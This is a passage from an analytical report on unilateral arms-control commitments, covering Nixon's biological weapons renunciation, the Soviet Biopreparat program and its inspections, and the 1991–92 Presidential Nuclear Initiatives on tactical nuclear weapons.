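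The president's science advisers reported that biological weapons were slow to act, unpredictable and did not keep well in storage. They had little use on the battlefield, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal did not need them for deterrence. Many officers also disliked them. The National Security Council concluded that the weapons' value for retaliation was "not great" and that the United States should keep its chemical weapons instead.

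Another argument for renunciation concerned proliferation. In 1964 the CIA had warned that any reasonably modern state, and many poorer ones, would find few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons far more than they would help the United States. The US therefore had an interest in discouraging everyone from acquiring them, which it could hardly do while making its own.

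In the inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, *G* was small for the United States, which would have gained little from keeping the weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. But *G* was not zero, because trials on land and at sea had convinced the US Army that a large-scale biological attack could work. Nixon was therefore giving up more than Johnson had in 1964.

Nixon also had much to gain politically. Around 5,000 scientists had signed a petition for a review of US policy and an end to herbicide use in Vietnam. The public was angry about open-air nerve agent tests and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea. US diplomats expected a difficult autumn at the United Nations if their government had no settled position. The day after the announcement, according to the National Security Archive, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this. Nixon privately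 dismissed the treaty that followed, and he did not mention the renunciation in his memoirs.

These motives do not make the pledge less reliable, since later presidents would have little reason to want the weapons back.

### Destroying the stocks in public

Destruction began in July 1971 and finished the following year. The press covered it widely, and the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, are sure that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers followed it. The government converted its weapons facilities to civilian use. A facility at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, became a center for toxicological research. The government also published more about its remaining research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and he accepted.

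This was demonstrative verification on a larger scale than the single closed reactor of 1964. Visitors could confirm that the United States had destroyed its declared stocks, but they could not rule out undeclared ones. In 1975 a US Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, investigated one such stock, a small and militarily unimportant quantity of toxin that CIA staff had kept in spite of Nixon's order. The agency's former director, Richard Helms, told the senators he had thought that all the agency's biological weapons were at Fort Detrick, the Army's main biological research center. If a CIA director could be wrong about what his own agency held, a foreign government was even less likely to know.

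Destroying stocks of biological weapons is a weaker commitment than destroying missiles, because a state can regrow the stocks quickly. Converting the factories and moving the staff to other work are harder to reverse.

### From the renunciation to the treaty of 1972

Until 1968, negotiators had treated chemical and biological weapons together. That year Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, arguing that a ban on them might be easier to agree, and in 1969 it presented a draft treaty. When Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would support the draft, he said that only Canada had done so until then. The Soviet Union still insisted on a single treaty covering both.

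In August 1970 US diplomats in Geneva reported signs that the Soviet position might be changing. In March 1971 the Soviet Union put forward its own draft of a separate biological treaty, and on 5 August the two governments presented identical texts. The texts left out two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Nicholas Sims, who wrote a history of the treaty, complained that the two powers had "rushed" and "gutted" it.

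Without the US renunciation, a treaty would probably have come later. While the United States had a biological arsenal and no settled policy on it, it could not promote a ban. Once it had given up the arsenal, it could support the British draft without demanding anything for itself. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament negotiator, called the renunciation the only true disarmament measure since the Second World War.

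But sixteen months passed before the Soviet Union offered its draft treaty, and it had other reasons for doing so. Its relations with China had deteriorated, the arms race was expensive, and both superpowers wanted progress in their talks on nuclear missiles, which mattered much more to them. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it had little reason to hold up a treaty over verification. This may partly explain why the treaty has no inspections.

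The Office of the Historian notes that Nixon's announcement was supposed to help win Senate approval for both the BWC and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate approved neither during his first term, and the United States did not join them until 1975, so US restraint rested on a presidential decision for more than five years.

### The secret Soviet program

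The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. According to Leitenberg, the decision to expand the program massively came at the end of 1971, a few months after the Soviet Union and the United States had presented identical drafts of the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1972. On either account, the Soviet Union was preparing to violate the treaty at about the time it signed it.

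The new program was spread across the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants, which would begin production if leaders expected a major war with the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. He concluded that the Soviet Union would have used the weapons against Europe and China, because the available aircraft could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

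Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why the leadership took this course, because the files from the time are still classified. Most of what historians know comes from scientists in Biopreparat, who did not have the clearances to learn how the top leaders made decisions. Zilinskas points to the threats that Soviet leaders saw abroad and to the way the Soviet military acquired weapons. He also points to leading scientists, who presented genetic engineering as a military necessity to get money for it at a time when Soviet biology had fallen far behind.

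The US government may have given the Soviet Union another motive. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran a deception operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about US chemical and biological research. They continued it for more than a year after Nixon's announcement, while other officials were planning how to destroy the weapons. During that time, a double agent told the Soviet side that the United States still had a secret offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

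Historians disagree about how much damage the operation did, and Leitenberg's own assessments have differed. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the program, called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as suggesting that it may have led to the massive expansion of work on anthrax weapons. Two years later, Leitenberg told a committee of the US Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, and on Communist Party documents that never mention the operation.

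The documents are weak evidence on this point because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, though they depend on memories from decades earlier. The Soviet program would probably have expanded without the deception, because it was already more than forty years old when the false messages began and its scientists had their own reasons to want it to grow. The deception could have made parts of the program larger, and it gave Soviet officials who wanted to disbelieve the renunciation something to cite.

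Sergei Rogov, who headed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed US assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Soviet intelligence never found a secret US biological weapons program between 1971 and 1992, but this evidently did not end the suspicion. Some Russian scholars still maintain that US biological weapons research continued after 1969.

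### How the program came to light

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Western governments became suspicious but organized no joint response. From 1984 the US administration told Congress every year that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. American and British intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of information by then, but not enough to persuade their political leaders to confront Moscow.

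In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The US and British governments jointly protested the Soviet biological weapons program in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the program existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, and that senior officials had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program.

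Under pressure, Gorbachev invited a US and British team to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), written by a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, gives the most detailed account. The two sides had spent months negotiating the conditions of the visits, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Staff kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming there was a quarantine. At one institute, senior officials contradicted technicians who had just admitted what they were working on.

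In December 1991, a Soviet team visited four US sites in return. It saw rusting equipment and derelict buildings from before 1969, which Soviet officials then cited as evidence that the United States had kept its production capacity in reserve. The United States had left them standing partly because demolition was expensive.

### The joint statement of 1992 and its visits

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia publicly admitted that there had been an offensive program. Leitenberg says that the United States forced the admission and that, by Yeltsin's account, the work had continued until March 1992. On 11 April Yeltsin outlawed by decree any program in Russia that violated the BWC. He also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the program, but they kept their posts, and new defectors reported that work was continuing.

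Senior US, British and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992. On 14 September their governments issued a joint statement, which the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces in full. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site, and cut the staff of its military biological programs by half and their research funding by 30 percent. It agreed to visits at any time to any non-military biological site, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording. Comparable visits to US and British sites would follow the first visits to Russia.

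The statement was weaker on military sites. It only set up working groups to "address" visits to them, on a reciprocal basis and under rules that the three governments had yet to agree. Leitenberg nevertheless describes it as a Russian commitment to open the defense ministry's facilities. US officials were hopeful but had doubts. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reports one as saying that the Russians in the room might not know everything that had happened over twenty years.

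The visits began in November 1992 with an official Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. US and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators found nothing wrong, and the observers left frustrated. US and British experts had visited five non-military sites by early 1994 (Hansard 1994). At three of them, Kelly and his colleagues found signs of past weapons work, such as hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. The visits corroborated what Pasechnik had told them but produced no conclusive proof.

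The arrangement then broke down for several reasons, which Kelly sets out:

- **Definition of a site.** Some plants shared their grounds with other suspect organizations. Russia defined each site by its legal ownership, and would open a neighboring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.
- **Reciprocity.** Gorbachev's original invitation had been one-sided, but Soviet officials soon asked for return visits. These kept the process going and also gave Moscow a way to turn attention to Western facilities.
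- **Commercial secrets.** The Russian team asked to see two plants owned by the US drug company Pfizer. Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before the company agreed.
- **Past activity.** The United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their old programs in April 1994. Russia's own account, that October, fell well short of what they expected.
- **Military sites.** The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting them, and no visit took place.

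Leitenberg blames Yeltsin's lack of interest and the Russian negotiators, who he says wrecked the talks between 1993 and 1996. Kelly agrees that Russia withheld the essential information, but also describes a loss of will on all sides. The United States had other business with Russia that looked easier to settle. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US secretary of state in April 1996, which the secretary never answered.

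US drug companies were so unhappy about the Russian inspection visits that they lobbied against a wider inspection system. Kelly considers this one reason why the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the BWC in July 2001. Rissanen reports that in December, less than two hours before a BWC conference was due to close, the US delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group that had been negotiating the protocol.

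### What the three commitments did about the Soviet program

Nixon's pledge had no visible effect on Soviet weapons work, but it still protected US interests because it did not depend on a Soviet response. When the United States learned in 1989 how large the Soviet program was, it did not resume its own. A pledge conditional on Soviet restraint would have been much harder to keep.

The BWC did not stop the program either. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could violate it for years with little chance of being caught, and the penalty was small when it was, so both *p* and *L* in the inequality were low. Bush signed START with Gorbachev in July 1991, after more than a year of Soviet denials about biological weapons. The treaty did make the secret program illegal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were its three depositaries, the governments responsible for keeping its official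 texts, and this gave Washington and London a recognized basis for their protests. Yeltsin's decree of April 1992 also rested on the duties Russia had inherited under the treaty.

Only the visits under Gorbachev's invitation and the 1992 joint statement brought foreign experts into suspect buildings. By 1994 some facilities were dismantling equipment or changing their work, though Kelly could not tell how much the visits had contributed. Russia's economic collapse had forced some institutes to look for civilian customers. The institutes needed the aid that Western countries later offered for converting Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities. According to Leitenberg, this aid gave outsiders better access than the joint statement had and satisfied them that the work there was legitimate.

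None of this opened the defense ministry's three main biological laboratories to outsiders, and Leitenberg noted in 2014 that they were still closed. Zilinskas records that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials abandoned Russia's admission and went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive and had broken no law.

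## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92

In late 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States announced the deepest nuclear cuts either had ever made. Soviet leaders were still hiding their biological weapons program at the time. President George H. W. Bush went first, in a televised speech on 27 September, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. In January 1992 Bush announced a second round, and Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, followed a day later. These four announcements make up the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs).

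Most of the cuts fell on tactical nuclear weapons, which included artillery shells, land mines, warheads for short-range missiles, anti-submarine depth bombs, and bombs for fighter aircraft. The United States kept many of them in Europe and South Korea, mainly because it expected the Soviet bloc's conventional forces to be stronger than NATO's. No treaty limited them. Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that nuclear arms treaties covered only long-range weapons and land-based intermediate-range missiles.

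### Three weeks of preparation

On 19 August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to take power, a day before eight republics planned to sign a treaty that would have turned the Soviet Union into a much looser confederation. The coup collapsed within three days. According to *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011), the US government did not know during the coup whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the Soviet General Staff controlled the nuclear arsenal.

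Bush was on vacation in Maine when he told his aides to draw up new disarmament proposals. They put the package together in about three weeks, partly from ideas officials had discussed before. The group was small and left out the State Department until the last moment, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Some defense officials had doubts but could see that Bush meant to go ahead.

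Bush's advisers worried most about the short-range warheads, which were small, portable and scattered across the Soviet Union. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan looked likely to become independent with nuclear weapons on their soil. Soviet officials shared these worries. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with its own armed wing, had already tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons.

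Some of the alarm turned out to be unnecessary. The Soviet military had begun moving tactical warheads back to Russia in 1990, and Corin writes that by early 1991 the only ones left outside Russia were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Handler's *The September 1991 PNIs and the Elimination, Storing and Security Aspects* (2001) gives later dates, with warheads remaining in the Baltic states and Central Asia until December 1991. There were also 3,429 Soviet strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The PNIs did much less about those, and later US funding helped to secure them.

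Money was another motive. The US budget deficit had reached about $200 billion in 1990 and was growing. Bush asked whether any military change could save money while showing that the world had changed. Earlier in September, the Senate had voted against funding two mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that Bush's package cancelled all three. Bush might well have lost these programs anyway.

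Many of the weapons had also lost their supporters. Joint Chiefs chairman Colin Powell had commissioned a study that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons could do the same work. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his policy staff had opposed the idea. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. In a memoir that Handler cites, Scowcroft gave political reasons for the choice of weapons: German reunification had made short-range weapons there undesirable, South Korea was suggesting that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from the country, and Japan and New Zealand objected to visits by ships that might be carrying nuclear arms.

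The Joint Chiefs' first draft of the plan would have eliminated all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, but civilian officials in the Defense Department insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

### The exchange of announcements

Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice. On the morning of 27 September, the senior US diplomat in Moscow, James Collins, briefed Gorbachev and apparently left a written summary. Bush telephoned him later that day. Bush also called the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, as well as Yeltsin, with whom he had never before discussed an arms control initiative.

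This was less warning than Gorbachev had given Reagan before announcing his test moratorium in 1985. But Bush asked for Gorbachev's reaction before going on television. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response. The two had also signed START, the treaty on long-range weapons, in July and had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which made a propaganda stunt less likely.

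Senior officials in Moscow still doubted that the offer was genuine, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, which Bidgood and Revill cite. There were several reasons to accept it. A Soviet official estimated later that October that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. Gorbachev also wanted to strengthen his standing with Bush while his position at home was weakening. Koch suggests another motive, that the other republics would be more willing to hand over warheads if Russia was going to destroy them rather than add them to its arsenal.

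A US team flew to Moscow to explain the package and press for a favorable reply. Shortly after the team landed on 5 October, the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the team leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that evening. Gorbachev's terms went further than any of the Americans had predicted.

| Announcement | What the state would do regardless | What it asked of the other side | What it left vague |
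|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Destroy all ground-launched tactical warheads. Take tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Take bombers and 450 older long-range missiles off alert. Cancel three missile programs. | Match the tactical cuts and destroy air defense warheads. Keep mobile missiles at their bases. Agree to eliminate land-based long-range missiles with multiple warheads. | How many naval warheads it would destroy and how many it would store |
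| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. Move naval and air defense warheads to "central storage" and destroy some. Take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. Stop nuclear tests for a year. | Destroy all naval tactical weapons. Put tactical aircraft weapons in central storage. Negotiate a binding treaty on tactical weapons. Join a declaration of no first use. | The size of the stockpile, the share of naval and air defense warheads to destroy, and the meaning of "central storage" |
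| Bush, 28 January 1992 | Stop at 20 B-2 bombers. End production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine missile warhead. Cancel the remaining small long-range missile. | Eliminate all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, in return for large US cuts. | How many bombers a "substantial portion" was, for conversion to mainly conventional use |
| Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Confirm Gorbachev's cuts on land. Destroy a third of naval tactical warheads and half of those for air defense and aircraft. End production of two bombers and of existing long-range cruise missiles for aircraft and ships. | Store the remaining tactical aircraft weapons. Eliminate long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Stop submarine combat patrols. | The totals to which the fractions applied |

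The United States was prepared to act alone on nearly everything in its column. Only the talks and the agreement on multiple-warhead missiles needed Soviet cooperation. These led to START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed a year later but which never took effect.

Gorbachev probably expected his conditional offers to fail. Putting both sides' tactical aircraft weapons in central storage would have required the United States to remove its bombs from Europe, which neither Washington nor most of its allies would accept. The United States ignored his call for a joint no-first-use declaration and was not ready to negotiate on tactical weapons, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

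### What the United States withdrew and destroyed

The Air Force took its bombers off alert the day after Bush's speech, and the missiles came off alert within days or weeks. South Korea's president announced in December 1991 that there were no nuclear weapons in his country. On 2 July 1992 Bush reported that all ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons were back on US territory. The Air Force squadron that flew the weapons home from Europe called the operation the largest movement of nuclear weapons in US history.

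Handler shows how quickly the armed forces lost the ability to use these weapons. In fiscal year 1991 the Army had 139 units certified to handle nuclear weapons, and a year later it had one. The Marine Corps went from 18 to none. The Navy went from 200 to 31 in two years. The government could have reversed the Navy's cuts by taking its cruise missile warheads out of storage, but to reverse the Army's it would have had to build new shells and retrain crews.

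Destroying the warheads took much longer than returning them to the United States, because a single plant, Pantex in Texas, dismantled them all. By Handler's count, the US pledges covered at least 3,050 warheads: 850 for the Lance missile, about 1,300 artillery shells and about 900 naval depth bombs. The government had planned to complete the work by 1998, but it extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003.

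The US figures are also hard to reconcile. By the end of fiscal year 1997 the Energy Department had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads, 320 more than officials had said in 1991 that they would destroy. It had also dismantled 2,242 bombs of the family that included the depth bomb, but did not say how many were for use at sea. After 1999 the department stopped publishing dismantlement totals, so outsiders lost their best means of following the last stage. The United States was much more open than Russia, but it had not agreed to share information and could stop at any time.

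### How much the initiatives added

Between December 1990 and December 1994, the US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, a cut of almost half. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) attributes most of the cut to the PNIs and the rest to START. Koch also attributes most of it to the PNIs.

The available counts support a somewhat smaller share. The 3,050 warheads in Handler's tally equal about 29 percent of the decline of 10,413. That is a minimum, since the United States also withdrew and retired many aircraft bombs. Handler estimated the whole US tactical stockpile at 7,165 warheads in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001, a drop of 5,495. If all of those warheads had left the stockpile by 1994 solely because of the PNIs, tactical cuts would account for about 53 percent of the decline, which serves as a rough upper figure.

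START and decisions made before Bush's speech each explain part of the remainder. The United States had already retired its nuclear land mines, several older army missiles, and the Navy's nuclear anti-aircraft and anti-submarine rockets, and it was still dismantling some of their warheads in the 1990s.

Skeptics argue that both countries would have made the tactical cuts anyway. Corin cites Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, who said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up would have become obsolete and been dismantled in any case. Some of Gorbachev's cuts to long-range forces would also have happened anyway. The three submarines he withdrew were already due for elimination under START, and the Soviet Union could not have afforded to keep the 6,000 warheads that the treaty allowed.

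In July 1990 NATO had called for the end of nuclear artillery in Europe, but only as part of an agreement with Moscow. Without Bush's speech, the US shells would probably have stayed in Germany during negotiations, which in the case of START had taken nearly a decade. The PNIs therefore seem to have changed the timing of the US cuts more than their eventual size. The timing mattered because Ukraine and Belarus were about to become independent with Soviet warheads on their soil, and long negotiations could have delayed the removal of the tactical ones.

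### Russian withdrawals and the missing numbers

The Soviet and Russian militaries met the most urgent goal, removing their tactical weapons from Belarus by the spring of 1992 and from Ukraine by early May. They moved more slowly within Russia, where by some reports certain weapons stayed with their units until 1996 or 1997.

Russian generals said they planned to finish destroying naval warheads by 1995 or 1996, aircraft and air defense warheads by 1996 or 1997, mines by 1998, and artillery shells and missile warheads by 2000. Outsiders could not check whether Russia kept to this schedule and did not know how many warheads it had started with. Neither side had agreed to disclose its totals, and UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* notes that the two governments declared only the proportions they would eliminate or store.

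Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from 15,000 to almost 22,000 warheads. Russia has said since 2004 that it has cut the total by 75 percent. That would mean it destroyed or retired 11,250 warheads and kept 3,750 if it started with 15,000, or got rid of about 16,300 and kept 5,400 if it started with 21,700. The official percentage is therefore consistent with cuts that differ by about 5,000 warheads, more than the United States pledged to destroy in all.

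Outside estimates of how many weapons the PNIs removed from service vary for the same reason. Corin says that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, which fits the low estimate of the Soviet stockpile. Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more.

Accounts differ even on how much Moscow promised. A CIA report of November 1991, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would destroy almost 75 percent of the Soviet tactical stockpile, though the agency doubted that he could carry them out. Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the Russian general in charge of nuclear storage, said in 2007 that Gorbachev's and Yeltsin's pledges together came to 64 percent and that Russia had exceeded them.

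A promise to destroy every weapon of one kind is easier to judge because compliance doesn't depend on the original number. If a state has promised to destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, a single remaining shell is a breach. This fits Schelling's preference for simple limits. The promises to destroy a third or a half needed an agreed starting count, and the promise to destroy "some" was almost impossible to break.

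After Gorbachev's speech, the US team in Moscow and its Soviet counterparts agreed to exchange regular reports on what each side had done. The first reports were detailed, but the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange ended. From 1997, Russia and NATO reported their progress to each other as percentages in a new joint council. These exchanges stopped in 1999, when NATO went to war over Kosovo.

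The initiatives provided for no inspections, and satellites were a poor substitute. At an air base in Arizona, the United States left several hundred cut-up B-52 bombers in the open for months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. Warheads can't be displayed this way because they are small, sit in bunkers and have to be taken apart in secret. A visitor or a satellite might confirm that a ship's launchers or a storage site had closed, but not that Russia had destroyed a third of its naval warheads.

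The phrase "central storage" also caused a dispute. US officials thought it meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. Russia took it to mean any site under the Defense Ministry's nuclear directorate, including some at naval bases, where the navy could quickly put the weapons back on its ships. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia no longer deployed them at sea but could do so "if necessary". Both readings of the phrase are reasonable, and if American and Soviet officials had negotiated a text, one side would probably have asked for a definition.

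### Charges of noncompliance and Russia's replies

US officials began to doubt Russian compliance within a year or two. At the 2000 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, Russia reported that it had kept its promises and removed tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. It said it would finish destroying warheads that year but did not later confirm that it had. At another treaty meeting in the spring of 2004, the Russian delegation said the work was "almost complete" and blamed the delay on a lack of money and dismantling capacity. These excuses were plausible, since limited capacity had also delayed the United States.

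That October the Russian government said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which a Foreign Ministry representative called a goodwill gesture. According to Verkhovtsev, however, by 2007 Russia had finished eliminating warheads for ground-launched weapons, the only category it had described as incomplete in 2004. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely finished its cuts two or three years after disowning its promise to make them. If so, Russia was no longer making the cuts because of the promise. The warheads were aging, and it had its own reasons to get rid of them.

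The dispute sharpened in February 2018, when the Trump administration's review of nuclear policy listed the PNIs among the commitments that Russia was violating. Russia's Foreign Ministry answered that the initiatives were not legally binding but "remain fully relevant for us today". It did not explain why it had returned to a commitment it had rejected fourteen years earlier. Later in 2018, Koch noted that several Russian officials had recently denied any political obligation. Many of them reportedly saw the PNIs as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak.

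In reports to the Senate, the State Department has put Russia's active tactical stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads. It says these include nuclear mines and warheads for ground-launched missiles, two categories that Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to eliminate completely. If the department is right, Russia either kept some of the old warheads or destroyed them and built new ones for newer missiles. Building new ones would also be hard to reconcile with the initiatives, because Yeltsin said in January 1992 that Russia had stopped producing these kinds of warheads.

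Public evidence is not enough to establish which of the two governments is right. The Iskander, a Russian short-range missile that entered service in the 2000s, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to believe that Russia had deployed it with nuclear warheads, but they could not rule it out because some of the bases had suitable storage. Russia could settle much of the question by publishing its holdings, but it has never done so.

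### The initiatives in 2026

In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. By the end of that year, Belarusian leader Alexander Lukashenko had said the deliveries were complete. Independent analysts have used satellite images to follow the construction of a likely storage site there, but the images cannot show whether warheads are inside.

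Putin defended the move by noting that the United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries in Europe. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had raised this issue when they offered to store their tactical aircraft weapons if the United States did the same. The United States declined, so Russia never promised to keep such weapons at home. Russian aircraft bombs in Belarus would not break the PNIs. Nuclear warheads for Iskander missiles there would be much harder to reconcile with the pledge to eliminate warheads for short-range missiles. In either case, Russia has publicly reversed the withdrawal of spring 1992, one of the main results Bush had wanted.

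The United States is also preparing a partial reversal. It had retired its last nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, but in 2018 the Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. President Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress continued to fund it and in December 2023 passed a law requiring the Navy to have it in service by 2034. Two years later, President Trump announced plans for a class of battleships that would carry it. Developing the missile does not break any pledge, because Bush did not rule out new weapons, but putting it on ships or attack submarines would reverse the withdrawal he announced in September 1991.

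Supporters of the missile argue that the United States needs it because Russia kept so many tactical weapons. Russian compliance is thus part of the US case for reversing the cuts, even though Bush had said they did not depend on Moscow.

Several of the original measures are still in place. The United States has not rebuilt its nuclear artillery or short-range army missiles and has not announced a return to round-the-clock bomber alert. Russia has not announced a return of tactical nuclear weapons to its surface ships. Both countries still have tactical bombs for aircraft, which the PNIs reduced but did not ban. As Bidgood and Revill noted in 2026, no treaty limits either side's tactical weapons.

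Measures that removed a whole type of weapon the armed forces no longer wanted lasted best, while those that put useful weapons in storage were the weakest. In the inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, the chance of detection, *p*, was always low for warheads in bunkers, so compliance depended on *G*, the gain from cheating. *G* was close to zero for US artillery shells, but it rose for Russia during the 1990s as its conventional forces declined and its military planners relied more on nuclear weapons.

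### A model or a special moment

Sokov and Potter argue that the PNIs were a success worth copying. They point out that no treaty has cut nuclear weapons so deeply, and that the reductions continued when relations worsened. Today they see most promise in confidence-building steps much smaller than those of 1991. For example, military aircraft over the Baltic and Black Seas could keep their transponders on, or NATO could promise not to move its nuclear bombs further east while Russia promised not to add tactical weapons nearby.

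Koch also considered the PNIs a success, as did everyone she interviewed for her history of them. One reason was that the United States had been willing to make its cuts even if Moscow did nothing. By that standard the initiatives could hardly have failed, so their success is little evidence of whether a state can use the method to change a rival's behavior. Koch thought the approach was unlikely to be repeated, because an unusual combination of circumstances had made it possible.

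Several of those circumstances no longer exist between the United States and Russia. In 1991, Washington and Moscow had both recently finished a round of nuclear modernization, had few new long-range weapons in development, and needed to save money. The US military had just seen in the Gulf War how much its precision conventional weapons could do. Above all, both governments wanted Soviet warheads to stay under central control, so the United States benefited from Soviet cuts and Moscow gained an excuse to make them. Neither had much reason to fear that the other would exploit its restraint.

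Later US presidents tried the method without those advantages. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Putin that the United States would cut its arsenal by two-thirds, and proposed that the two countries make such cuts without a formal agreement, as in 1991. Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty. They compromised on the Moscow Treaty of 2002, a very short text with no verification provisions. In January 2013 Barack Obama, hoping to avoid a fight in the Senate, proposed a joint declaration that would lower the limit on deployed long-range warheads by about a third, to 1,000. Russia refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defense and long-range conventional weapons.

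In both cases the United States preferred an informal arrangement, partly to avoid Congress, and Russia resisted it. Sokov and Potter write that Russian experts widely regard even the Moscow Treaty as a needless concession. Sokov and Potter expected the main obstacle to new PNIs to come from Moscow, which is more comfortable with binding agreements.

The special circumstances of 1991 explain the size of the cuts better than treating the PNIs as a general model does. A rival is unlikely to give up thousands of weapons in response to a speech unless it already has reasons to get rid of them. But Bush and Gorbachev's process is easier to reuse than their result is to repeat. They prepared quickly in small groups, spoke privately before speaking in public, and separated the steps each would take alone from those that needed the other's consent.

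Recent offers of unilateral limits have come from Russia. In 2019, after the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles collapsed, Russia declared that it would not deploy them. The moratorium has since ended, but Dmitry Stefanovich argues in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted. Russia also said it would stay within the limits of New START, the last treaty on long-range weapons, for at least a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. In March 2026, Stefanovich wrote that Russia still appeared to be observing those limits to some extent.

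## No-first-use pledges and paired detargeting statements

A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first. It concerns only what a government would do in a future war, so a state can make one without moving any warheads, and a rival watching by satellite might see no change. The same is largely true of detargeting statements, in which governments announce that they have stopped aiming missiles at one another. By contrast, when the United States and Russia withdrew tactical weapons in 1991–92, they left some visible evidence, such as units that no longer trained with nuclear weapons.

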